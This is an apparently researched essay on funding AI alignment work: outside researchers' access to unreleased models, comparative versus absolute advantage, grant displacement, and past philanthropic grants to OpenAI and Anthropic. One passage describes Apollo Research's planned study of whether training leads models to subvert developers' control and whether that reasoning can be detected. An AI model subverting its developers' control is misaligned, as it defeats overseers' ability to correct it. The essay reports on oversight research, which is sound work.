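Outside researchers who study an unreleased model need the company's permission to publish what they find, unlike a university using a microscope it bought. The company sets the terms of access, can withdraw it, and may look bad if the research succeeds.

Under the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot, OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request during the work. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may study at least one internal OpenAI model, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

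The ban on publishing results about internal models applies to the very studies that access was supposed to make possible. If a donor paid for a study of an unreleased model, OpenAI and its board could read the results, but other researchers couldn't. The board might act on them, so the money wouldn't necessarily be wasted. But most of the benefit would go to the company, which has its own reasons to pay for such information.

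Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people were to spend four months inside OpenAI. They planned to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

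By early December the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the access the company had initially intended to give and objected to Meinke trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote that the access was too limited to assess the claims. The talks are continuing, so the final scope may be wider.

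An outside assessor that depends on an AI company for access risks what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that is useful only if the other cooperates, and the other can then demand better terms. The assessor can refuse a bad offer before it has recruited anyone. Once six people have set aside four months for the project, refusing would waste their preparation, so the assessor may accept worse terms than it would have at the start. A donor who pays for the team in advance makes this worse unless the grant depends on a signed access agreement.

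Assessors have some bargaining power. OpenAI has argued, Faisal notes, that outside organisations make government-led oversight less necessary. That argument is weaker if those organisations publicly call their access inadequate. Before the dispute, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo took part anyway, but with the right to explain the pilot's limits.

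Outside evaluators can't be assumed to have the right to complain publicly about the access they get. In the replies to *Model access for third-parties*, one person asked whether METR would be free to do so if a company denied it necessary access. Someone from METR answered that it could at some point, usually in its report on the model. If the company had not yet announced the model, METR would probably wait for the release and meanwhile complain to the company about any rules the company was breaking. If the missing access meant METR couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe, it would also tell the government. The person who answered develops test methods and does not run the evaluations, and called this a guess.

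Another participant defended keeping special access secret, because publicity makes whoever has it a target for hackers and may lead other groups to pester the company for the same treatment. As long as outsiders depend on companies' goodwill, this person argued, access should burden the companies as little as possible. A critic replied that companies can ignore unwanted requests with almost no effort, and that safety groups would be silencing themselves for no good reason.

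The critic has the better case, at least about disclosing whether a group works with or without safeguards. If nobody knows who has which access, a donor can't tell whether a project is feasible, and a second group can't point to the first as a precedent. Keeping passwords and security arrangements private doesn't require hiding that the access exists.

### Access programmes and legal duties

AI companies have long given outside researchers some access voluntarily. *AI labs can boost external safety research* records that OpenAI shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before its release and later let customers fine-tune GPT-4o. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment using that fine-tuning service. The paper lists no fine-tuning or deep access at Anthropic except for one named researcher. Such voluntary access often depends on knowing the right employee. NPR reports that Tomek Korbak,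 one of three safety staff whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

A formal programme can preserve researchers' access even if they lose a friendly contact at the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes through which cybersecurity groups can apply for fewer restrictions, but the commenter who listed them knew of no equivalent for the safeguards that block AI research. Creating one should take fairly little work, since a company would need to check only a limited number of applicants. The company would still have to decide who counts as a safety researcher, and it might hesitate to admit its sharpest critics.

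Companies may become more willing to grant access as their security improves. Another commenter expects AI companies to rely less on trusting their own employees and more on making internal tools safe even if an intruder gets hold of them. Once a fine-tuning service is safe enough for thousands of staff, opening it to a fifth as many outsiders would add little risk. The same commenter argues that safety staff at AI companies have a selfish reason to help, because most of them will probably be outsiders to the leading company when safety research matters most.

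AI companies could avoid much of the bargaining over access by publishing data, as OpenAI did with its figures on how well its models predict text. Any researcher can use published figures without an agreement, and the company can't take them back.

The law could make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get computing power, engineering support and at least 20 business days for most tasks. These are useful minimums, but "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much to the company's judgment, and the code lets it weigh access against security.

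People other than evaluators also need access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers. A mathematician or psychologist who wants to know how a model came to deceive people belongs to none of these groups unless the work counts as an evaluation. A legal duty to provide access would fill the gap in the division rule only if it explicitly covered research, and legislators would find that harder to justify than requiring a safety test before release.

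Companies have real security concerns, since each extra person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security not obstruct safety-critical evaluation and that companies, evaluators and governments agree on common levels of access. Working on the company's premises, as OpenAI's assessors do, reduces the risk of theft. But it also makes working for two companies at once harder, so it suits a deep study of one model better than a comparison of several.

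### Computers, secondments and open-weight models

AI companies are short of computing power, so a charity that owned a data centre could offer to rent it to one of them in return for access to the company's best models. The company would lose that computing power if it broke the agreement, which gives the charity leverage that a research grant lacks. But a billion-dollar data centre would cost about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the whole field in 2026. If the deal failed, the charity could recover most of the money by renting to someone else, but it would be exposed to a volatile rental market. Even a contract would not have overridden the Commerce Department in June 2026.

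Secondment costs much less. A charity would keep paying its researchers while they worked inside a company with most of an employee's access but no shares. Bank regulators already work full time in the offices of some of the banks they supervise. The main limitation is the number of places. A company of 5,000 people that accepted secondees equal to 5% of its workforce would have 250 places for auditors, alignment researchers and everyone else. The company would probably also demand strict confidentiality, which could make it hard for secondees to take what they learned to the next company.

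Researchers without access to companies' models can use open-weight models instead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, it said the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A six-month lag hardly matters for general questions about how models learn undesirable behavior, but it matters a lot if researchers need the model to assist with their work and progress accelerates as Nardo forecasts.

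### When buying access is worth it

The alternative is to pay a company to do the research itself. Which is cheaper depends partly on how many projects can share the cost of access. Let F be the cost of negotiating access and meeting the company's security requirements, n the number of projects that use it, c the cost of each project, and q the chance that the company ends access before a project is finished. Each finished project then costs, on average,

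(F / n + c) / (1 − q)

Suppose access costs $2 million to arrange, each outside project costs another $500,000, and a company would want $1 million to do each project itself. If access is secure, buying it is cheaper only if the donor funds more than four projects. With ten projects, buying access is cheaper per completed project only if the company is expected to cut off fewer than three of them. If the company is expected to cut off half the projects, buying access isn't cheaper however many the donor funds.

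The formula favours arranging outside access for questions that many researchers share, such as a family of fine-tuning experiments on one model. It also shows why a public service is so valuable. The company has already covered most of F, and it is less likely to withdraw a product from thousands of customers than to end access it gave one team as a favour. A single question about how one company trained one model is a poor reason to arrange access from scratch, especially when the answer depends on what the company's staff remember. Paying the company to answer it will usually be cheaper, if the company is willing to do the work and publish it.

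Cost matters less for independent checks of a company's claims about its own models, because the company can't do these checks itself. A donor should pay for outside access for them if the agreement protects publication of the main findings, and should hold back most of the money until the company has signed the agreement.

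## When absolute advantage matters more than comparative advantage

Even where outside researchers can get the access they need, a company may be able to do the same work with fewer resources. Its staff already know the models, and it has the computers and engineers to run an experiment soon after someone thinks of it. A team has an absolute advantage in a kind of work if it produces more than another team from the same resources, and AI companies could well have an absolute advantage in most alignment research, including theory. People who want donors to fund outsiders anyway often argue that outsiders have a comparative advantage in theory, because they give up less other work to do it. This argument comes from the economics of trade, and it holds only under conditions that a donor may not meet.

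### Ricardo's wine and cloth

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making fixed quantities of cloth and wine. The table gives the labour each country would need.

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 workers for a year | 120 workers for a year |
| Portugal | 90 workers for a year | 80 workers for a year |

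Portugal needs less labour for both goods, so it has the absolute advantage in both, but its lead is larger in wine. The 90 Portuguese workers who make the cloth could instead make 1.125 times the fixed quantity of wine, while the 100 English workers who make the cloth could make only 0.83 times that quantity. England gives up less wine to make cloth, so it has the comparative advantage in cloth.

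England and Portugal need 390 workers if each makes its own cloth and wine, but 360 for the same output if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine. Trade lets them share the saving.

They could save even more if English workers and capital moved to Portugal and made the cloth there. The same output would then take 340 workers. Ricardo agreed that making both goods in Portugal would "undoubtedly be advantageous" to English capitalists and to consumers in both countries. But he expected most owners to keep their capital at home because they feared for money they could not watch over and disliked living under a foreign government. He saw no such barrier within England, where capital would soon move from London to Yorkshire if it earned more there.

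### The same argument for alignment research

Suppose that $1 million buys the following amounts of useful work. A frontier experiment here means one on a company's newest models.

| | Frontier experiments | Theory | Experiments given up for one unit of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | 10 units | 6 units | 1.67 |
| Outside team | 2 units | 5 units | 0.4 |

The company is better at both experiments and theory. But to do the same amount of theory, it gives up four times as many experiments as the outsiders do, so by Ricardo's reasoning the company should run experiments and the outsiders should do theory.

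If each team has $1 million and the field needs five units of theory, this division works very well. The outsiders supply the theory and the company runs ten units of experiments. If the company supplied the theory instead, it would spend about $833,000 on it and could run 1.7 units of experiments with the rest. The outsiders would run another two, for a total of 3.7.

The calculation assumes that each team has its own budget and that money can't move between them. It also assumes that both teams want the same things, and that the company runs the experiments when outsiders take over the theory. If the company spends its million on products instead, the outsiders' work on theory hasn't freed any money for alignment.

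The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours works through a similar problem in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* Carlie would do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 or 4. If both jobs have room for everyone, both people should do outreach, and comparative advantage is irrelevant. If each job has room for only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 units instead of 6 if they swapped. But if Dave will take the only outreach job whatever Carlie does, she should do research. A company that will spend its money on products whatever donors do is like Dave in this last case, so a donor has to plan around it.

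### When the donor can fund either team

Suppose the company does spend its own million on products, so a grant would not displace any alignment spending, and a donor has another million to give to either team. The donor can buy ten units of experiments or six of theory inside the company, or two units of experiments or five of theory outside. If all units are equally valuable, the donor should fund experiments inside the company. A donor who followed the standard reasoning and funded outside theory would get half as much.

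If a unit of theory is worth more than 1.67 units of experiments, the donor should buy theory, but should still buy it from the company, which provides six units for what the outside team charges for five.

A donor still does better by funding only the company, even if theory and experiments are more useful together. Suppose the total benefit is the amount of experiments multiplied by the amount of theory, and nobody else pays for either. Spending half the money on company experiments and half on outside theory gives 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, while spending both halves at the company gives 5 × 3 = 15. Unlike Carlie, who can't do two jobs at once, the company can be funded to do both kinds of work.

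Later economists studied what happens when some resources can cross borders and others can't. In *Comparative and Absolute Advantage*, Jones (1980) modelled production that uses workers, who can't leave their country, and a second resource, which can go wherever it earns most. He found that the location of production depends on comparative advantage for the workers and absolute advantage for the "footloose" resource. A donor's money is footloose, while an outside mathematician who would never join a company is immobile, like Jones's workers.

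Jones's model also includes a case in which foreign workers are twice as productive at everything but are paid twice as much, so the footloose resource earns no more abroad than at home. Similarly, company researchers who get twice as much done for twice the pay are no better value for a donor. A donor therefore has to compare output per dollar, as in the example, and include the cost of computing.

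Some economists deny that mobile resources weaken comparative advantage. Boudreaux (2018), in *Does Factor Mobility Nullify the Principle of Comparative Advantage?*, reposted his 2004 reply to Paul Craig Roberts, an economist who thought that mobile capital undermined the case for free trade. Boudreaux argued that if even one person stays behind, that person will almost certainly have a comparative advantage in something and can gain from trade. This is a good answer to Roberts, but it is about what the people who stay should do. Boudreaux agrees with the objection that mobile resources go where they earn the most, which is generally where they are most productive.

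A comparative advantage is of little use to outside researchers if nobody pays them to use it. Bellino and Fratini (2019), in *Absolute Advantages and Capital Mobility in International Trade Theory*, question the belief that every country will specialise in producing at least one good. If every donor in the example funded only the team with the absolute advantage, the outside team would get nothing, even though it is nearly as good at theory as the company.

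The right comparison therefore depends on who is deciding and what they are able to move.

| Who is deciding | What they can move | What they should compare |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician who won't join a company | Their own time, between topics | What they and others would give up to cover each topic: comparative advantage |
| A company with a fixed alignment staff | Staff time, between projects | What its staff and outsiders would give up to do each project: comparative advantage |
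| A foundation that can fund anyone | Money, between teams | Useful work per extra dollar: absolute advantage |
| A foundation that can't fund companies | Money, between outside teams | Useful work per extra dollar outside companies |

Donors can also divide the work among themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* advises people who share a goal to work out the best allocation for the whole group and move towards it, instead of treating everyone else's choices as fixed. If one foundation can fund companies and another can't, the first should buy the ten units inside and the second should buy the five outside.

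A donor could try to reach the same kind of agreement with the company, for example by offering to fund outside theory if the company spends $1 million of its own money on experiments. If the company would otherwise have spent that money on products, the deal produces 15 units, compared with ten from a grant to the company. If the company had already planned the experiments, the donor has added only the five units of theory. The deal is therefore better than the grant if there is more than a 50% chance that the company would not have run the experiments without it. It is hard for a donor to know that chance.

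### Comparative advantage as a name for being good at something

Writers on philanthropy sometimes use "comparative advantage" in Ricardo's sense. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and donate to it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn relatively more, so Todd became chief executive. Leaving aside what Matt could do, Todd might have done more good by earning money. Comparative advantage was the right idea here because there was one position to fill, the organisation needed both a leader and money, and each person would adjust to the other's choice.

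Others use comparative advantage more loosely. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), describes job candidates who are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database. They conclude that they should stay because that is their comparative advantage. The post's author, who dealt with applicants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, replies that they have overlooked demand, since the world may need a mediocre graphic designer at a charity more than it needs the best person on that database. The author finds that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

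The same confusion can affect grants. A foundation that has always funded mathematicians may say that theory is its comparative advantage when it means that it knows how to choose mathematicians. That skill is useful, but it is only weak evidence that theory is the best use of the next dollar.

*Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an earlier post on the same forum, does consider demand. An experienced campaigner against factory farming who has a biology degree should normally research meat replacements and leave campaigning to people without scientific training. But if the world had plenty of such scientists and too few campaigners, the biologist should campaign. The post also warns people against comparing themselves only with their friends, who tend to have similar skills. A commenter adds that comparative advantage changes as new people arrive. Someone who leaves research for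 operations because a movement is short of managers may find a few years later that better managers have joined and that it is hard to return to research.

Alignment research could change in the same way. If many mathematicians entered the field, theory would become less scarce, and an outside team that can also do useful experiments might have to reconsider its choice to work on theory.

The strict claim that outsiders have a comparative advantage in theory depends on how much of each kind of work each team could produce, which is four amounts in the example. People who divide alignment work rarely provide these amounts. For example, Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability because the work doesn't require the largest models and produces publishable papers. That is a sensible reason to think universities would do it well, but it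 doesn't show what else they could do with the money or whether a company would do more with it. OpenAI's remark that AI companies lack a comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry could also be true even if a company produced more theory per dollar than anyone else, as it does in the example.

### When the specialists are fixed in number

The objection assumes that money can expand the company's team. If the team can't grow, a grant only moves people from one task to another, and the work they give up matters again. Suppose all the company's specialists are already running experiments. A grant for more experiments then adds nothing. A grant for theory adds six units of theory but removes ten of experiments, so the donor would do better to buy five units of theory outside the company, which doesn't displace any experiments.

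Most real cases will fall between a fixed team and one that can grow freely. If half the people working on a company grant are new hires and the other half would have run the same experiments anyway, the grant adds five units instead of ten, which is what outside theory would add. A donor in this example should therefore fund the company only if they expect more than half of the grant's staff to be new hires.

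Specialists could also come from product teams, but the company would lose their product work, which matters to it and not to the donor. If a team that costs $1 million would have earned the company $3 million by working on products, a company that cares only about money won't release it for less than $3 million. At that price, the donor gets ten units of experiments, or 3.3 units per million, which is worse than outside theory. At $2 million, experiments and outside theory give the donor the same return per dollar.

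Some evidence suggests that experienced people are the limiting resource. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who reported a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others, even where organisations had money. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them. AI companies also rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety methods into products, because nobody can learn that work outside an AI company.

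But outside teams need senior researchers too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of publications on hiring in the field through late April 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships that year and reports that experienced mentors are scarce throughout the field. A donor who funds a new outside team may be taking its leader from another outside team. Theory may be easier to expand, since a good mathematician from another field can bring years of relevant training, whereas few people have experience with a company's unreleased models.

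Where specialists are scarce, more money may raise their pay instead of buying more work. Most research spending goes to salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* used American wage data to show that a significant part of any increase in government research funding goes into higher wages, because the number of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. If half of a company grant went into pay rises, it would buy five units instead of ten. A single $1 million grant is too small to change wages across the field, but Coefficient Giving's grants together could raise them, both inside and outside companies. Higher pay should eventually attract more people, though they will need time to become senior.

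AI agents may ease the limit on staff by doing work that junior staff now do. The people MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They also found senior engineers much better at using AI tools, because juniors often accept badly designed code, so demand for experienced people could persist. Agents also need computing power, which AI companies are short of too. If a company can't get more chips this year, a grant moves chips between projects, just as it moves people.

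### The average million and the next one

The figure of ten units per $1 million may also mislead donors because it is an average, and they need to know what the next million would buy. A company team with $50 million has probably already run its most promising experiments, while a new outside team hasn't yet started on its best ideas. 80,000 Hours similarly guesses that, for alignment research as a whole, the first $10 million probably does more good than an increase from $100 million to $110 million.

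The faster a team's returns fall, the less a 1% larger budget raises its output. If it raises output by b%, the next million buys about b times as much as the average million. The company team averages ten units per million, so its next million buys about 10b. A new outside team's first million buys five units of theory. The company is therefore the better choice only if b is above 0.5, meaning that doubling its budget would raise its output by more than about 41%.

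Studies of other sciences suggest that returns diminish, but perhaps not that fast. *Big Science vs. Little Science* compared researchers with different amounts of funding and found that two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant of the same total size. Each small grant thus produced 60% as many as the large one, so doubling a grant raised output by two thirds, which corresponds to a b of about 0.74. In the example, the next million would buy 7.4 units inside the company, fewer than ten but more than five.

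*Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) studied 398 leaders of British life science groups and also found that doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. It concluded that funders would get more from a larger number of small groups, unless a junior researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a group leader. This favours new outside teams, if a donor can find people to lead them.

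Larger organisations can have advantages that larger teams lack. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers and found very mixed results. Of the 42 that reached at most one overall conclusion, 15 found that larger scale made research more productive and nine found that it made research less productive. Three studies of research teams found gains from scale and three found losses, but among studies of whole universities or institutes, nine found gains and three found losses. An AI company resembles an institute because many projects share its computers, software and engineers. A grant that starts a new project there can benefit from all of these, but a grant that adds a thirtieth person to an existing team may not.

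Outside teams also have diminishing returns. If the outside team already had several large funders and the same b of 0.74, its next million would buy 3.7 units of theory, and the company would keep its two-to-one lead. Diminishing returns therefore favour new or poorly funded outside teams much more than established ones.

### Work whose errors are independent

So far we have assumed that all units of work are equally valuable. Outside theory would beat the company's experiments in the original example only if each unit of theory were worth more than two units of experiments. To beat the company's own theory, each unit of outside theory would have to be worth only 1.2 times as much. One reason it might be worth more is that outsiders make different mistakes.

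Delaney and colleagues suggest that funders might back different "bets" from those the companies are making, as an investor spreads money across assets that are unlikely to lose value at the same time. The advantage of diversifying can be large even if the outsiders are less skilled than the companies' researchers.

Suppose a company reviews a flawed safety method and has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. A second company team would share the first team's tools and assumptions, so it would catch only half of the flaws the first team missed. Adding its review would reduce the chance that the flaw survives to 10%. An outside team misses 30% of all flaws, but its mistakes are independent of the company's, so it would catch 70% of the flaws the first team missed and reduce the chance to 6%.

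The outside review removes 14 percentage points of risk and the company's second review removes ten, so the outside review is worth 1.4 times as much. If the same ratio applied to theory, five outside units would be worth seven company units, more than the six the company could produce for the same money. If a unit of company theory is worth the same as a unit of experiments, the outside work would still be worth less than ten units of experiments. It would be worth at least as much as the experiments only if the second company team caught no more than 35% of the flaws the first had missed.

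Outside work is rarely as independent as this. Many outside researchers learned the field from the companies' papers, test their ideas on the companies' models and hope to work for a company later. An economist or a cryptographer who starts from different assumptions is more likely to notice what others in the field have overlooked, but they also have to understand the systems well enough to be right most of the time. An outside team that caught fewer than half of the flaws would add less than the second company team, even if its mistakes were completely independent.

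## What a donor's money buys inside a company

In the example, $1 million buys ten units of work from a company team and five from an outside team. Allowing for displacement d, the grant to the company adds

10 × (1 − d)

units of work. That is more than the outside team's five only if d is below 0.5, so the company's twofold lead in productivity disappears once half of the grant replaces the company's own money.

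Outside grants can displace money too. If other foundations would have paid for a fifth of the outside team's work, a grant to that team adds four units instead of five, and the company is the better choice until displacement there reaches 0.6.

A donor can't observe d. Asking the company's managers doesn't help much, because they have a reason to say that the project depends on the grant, and they may not know whether it does. Next year's budget will depend on this year's results and on what rivals do. A $1 million grant is also far too small to detect in the budget of a company as large as Anthropic.

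### Evidence from research subsidies

Governments have subsidised company research for decades, and economists have studied how much of that money replaces what companies would have spent themselves. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviews 33 sets of results. Public money replaced private money on balance in 11 of them, including nine of the 19 that looked at individual firms or parts of firms.

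Many of these studies compared firms that had subsidies with firms that didn't. This can hide displacement, because officials like to fund firms already about to expand. Bronzini and Iachini (2014) avoided the problem in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* by studying a programme in northern Italy that scored each application and funded those above a cut-off. Firms just above the cut-off should be much like firms just below it. Small firms that won a subsidy raised their investment by about the amount they received, which implies displacement near zero. Larger firms did not noticeably raise theirs, which implies displacement near one.

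Lach (2002) found a similar split among Israeli manufacturers in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* Each shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend about 11 more of their own. In large firms the effect was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the money went to large firms, so the average shekel of subsidy added 0.23 shekels of company spending, also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

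However, a firm's size alone does not determine whether a grant adds anything. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) concluded that grants from an American programme for small firms replaced the firms' own R&D spending dollar for dollar. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied the energy department's part of the same programme, using officials' rankings to compare firms that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed out. An early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, and the effects were stronger for firms short of money.

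A shortage of money probably best explains the whole pattern. A firm will do a promising project it can't afford if someone else pays, but a firm with plenty of cash will already be doing it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so by this reasoning displacement there should be close to one.

Subsidy programmes mostly support work that firms hope to sell. Even a company with unlimited cash has no commercial reason to prove a theorem about supervision, so a grant for that work could add a great deal. Studies of these programmes are therefore strong evidence against paying a company for research with a high private return, but much weaker evidence against paying it for research it would otherwise ignore.

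### Other costs of paying a company

In the commercial equilibrium, a company spends the money a grant frees on capabilities. Suppose each extra $1 million of capabilities spending does as much harm as two units of alignment work do good. The grant is then worth 10 × (1 − d) − 2d, and the break-even displacement falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. A donor who estimates the harm at ten units would need displacement below 0.25.

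A company may also keep some of its results private. If it publishes half of them, and the other half are worth only 40% as much because no other company can use them, the ten units fall to seven. Separately, if returns inside the company are falling at the rate suggested by a study of research grants, its next million buys 7.4 units instead of ten.

| Assumption | Company grant adds | Outside grant adds | Company is better if d is below |
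|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 × (1 − d) | 5 | 0.50 |
| A fifth of the outside grant is displaced | 10 × (1 − d) | 4 | 0.60 |
| Freed money does some harm | 10 × (1 − d) − 2d | 5 | 0.42 |
| Company's next million buys less than its average | 7.4 × (1 − d) | 5 | 0.32 |
| Company keeps half the results secret | 7 × (1 − d) | 5 | 0.29 |
| Secrecy and falling returns together | 5.2 × (1 − d) | 5 | 0.03 |

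These inputs are invented or borrowed from other sciences, but they show that two ordinary complications can together remove nearly all of a twofold advantage, even if the company diverts no money.

Dividing work by private return ignores how funding a company affects the donor. A foundation that pays a company for research needs the company's cooperation to finish the project, and it has told the public that the company deserves charitable money. Both make it awkward for the foundation to call the company reckless later.

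### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The best-known charitable grant to an AI company bought influence more than research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI was still a nonprofit, though it already spent most of its effort on advancing AI. It had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance.

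Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. It thought if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that only worked on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about the field and meet its leading researchers.

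The case for the grant depended heavily on the partnership. Suppose OpenAI spent a tenth of the grant on alignment without displacing any of its own alignment spending. At ten units of work per million dollars, that adds 30 units. Giving the same $30 million to outside teams at five units per million would have added 150, if enough such teams had existed in 2017. To match that, the board seat had to add another 120 units, which would have required Karnofsky to persuade OpenAI to move $12 million of its own money into alignment. It was not absurd to hope for that from a company that would soon raise billions.

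OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky held the seat until 2021, leaving after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year and was one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board. The following August, Fortune (2024) quoted the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that staff focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

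People who followed the grant disagree about almost every part of it. One supporter argued in 2023 that it was probably Open Philanthropy's best grant, because influence over OpenAI had increased the company's attention to alignment. The supporter thought that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be worth making the race 0.001% faster. A critic replied that even a 0.1% faster race might do more harm than the extra focus did good, but neither had a way to measure these percentages.

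The supporter also conceded that people who joined OpenAI because they worried about advanced AI may have brought powerful systems forward by six months to three years, while the $30 million did comparatively little. Most of them would have joined without the grant. But if the grant persuaded even a few capable researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work, that could have mattered more than the money.

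Hoffman (2017) made a related criticism in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, published within weeks of the announcement. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, namely the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

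OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million was nearly a third of what it spent that year. But OpenAI would probably have raised much of that money elsewhere. Its first backers had pledged up to $1 billion. A defender who had reread the correspondence from the time thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, or the first backers would have given more. If so, the grant added little research, and some critics were wrong to fear that it had brought OpenAI into being.

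The attempt to remove Altman is harder to judge. The board seat carried some power, since it contributed to a vote to dismiss the chief executive, and for a few days many people thought the dismissal would hold. Critics still take its failure as proof that the influence was worthless. A better criticism is that Open Philanthropy paid for lasting influence and then depended on one person to keep it. A conflict of interest was foreseeable, even if nobody could have foreseen Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy's own announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

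For a while, the influence seemed to have worked anyway. One observer said that OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for alignment justified the grant by itself, but OpenAI later disbanded its Superalignment team.

### Investors who wanted a safer company

Some of the same people tried a different approach with Anthropic, which they supported with investments instead of grants. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and long-standing donor to AI safety, led its first large funding round of $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to MergerLinks (2021). (Tallinn had also tried an actual gift to a company. Fortune (2020) reports that he donated money to a technology firm he had previously backed, and describes this as unusual.)

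A donor wants displacement, d, to be low, but an investor who worries about the race and plans to give away the profits should want it to be high. If ordinary venture capitalists would have supplied the money anyway, the investment does not speed up AI, and any profit goes to someone who will spend it on safety instead of luxuries. Otherwise, the investment helps to build a new AI company, for better or worse.

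In 2021 it was probably somewhere in between. Anthropic had no product, which puts off many investors, but its founders had built some of OpenAI's best-known models. The money helped create a company that is now one of the main competitors in the AI race and also does a great deal of alignment research, including the work on model organisms that you wouldn't predict from commercial incentives alone.

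Moskovitz seems unsure what his money bought. He was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (New York Times, quoted by Jacobine, 2026) reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, say they invested "to promote safety", and that he has worried publicly about Anthropic and the field moving too fast for society to control. He had earlier donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

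His posts show that an early backer can still criticise a company. But critics of such investments point out that an investor who keeps quiet at first to get into the funding round has already endorsed the company, and can't fully take that back by raising doubts later.

Companies and donors have also jointly funded researchers outside the companies. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, launched $10 million in grants for research on supervising very capable systems, including fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. The students stayed at their universities, so OpenAI could not move them to product work when it lost interest in the subject five months later. That is an advantage over paying for posts inside the company, where the staff would have been easy to reassign.

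### Resolution and the case for leaving

Coefficient Giving now uses its largest grants to build organisations outside the companies. It writes that many people, especially staff at AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. It is trying to recruit them through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It wants people who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own", which is close to the division rule.

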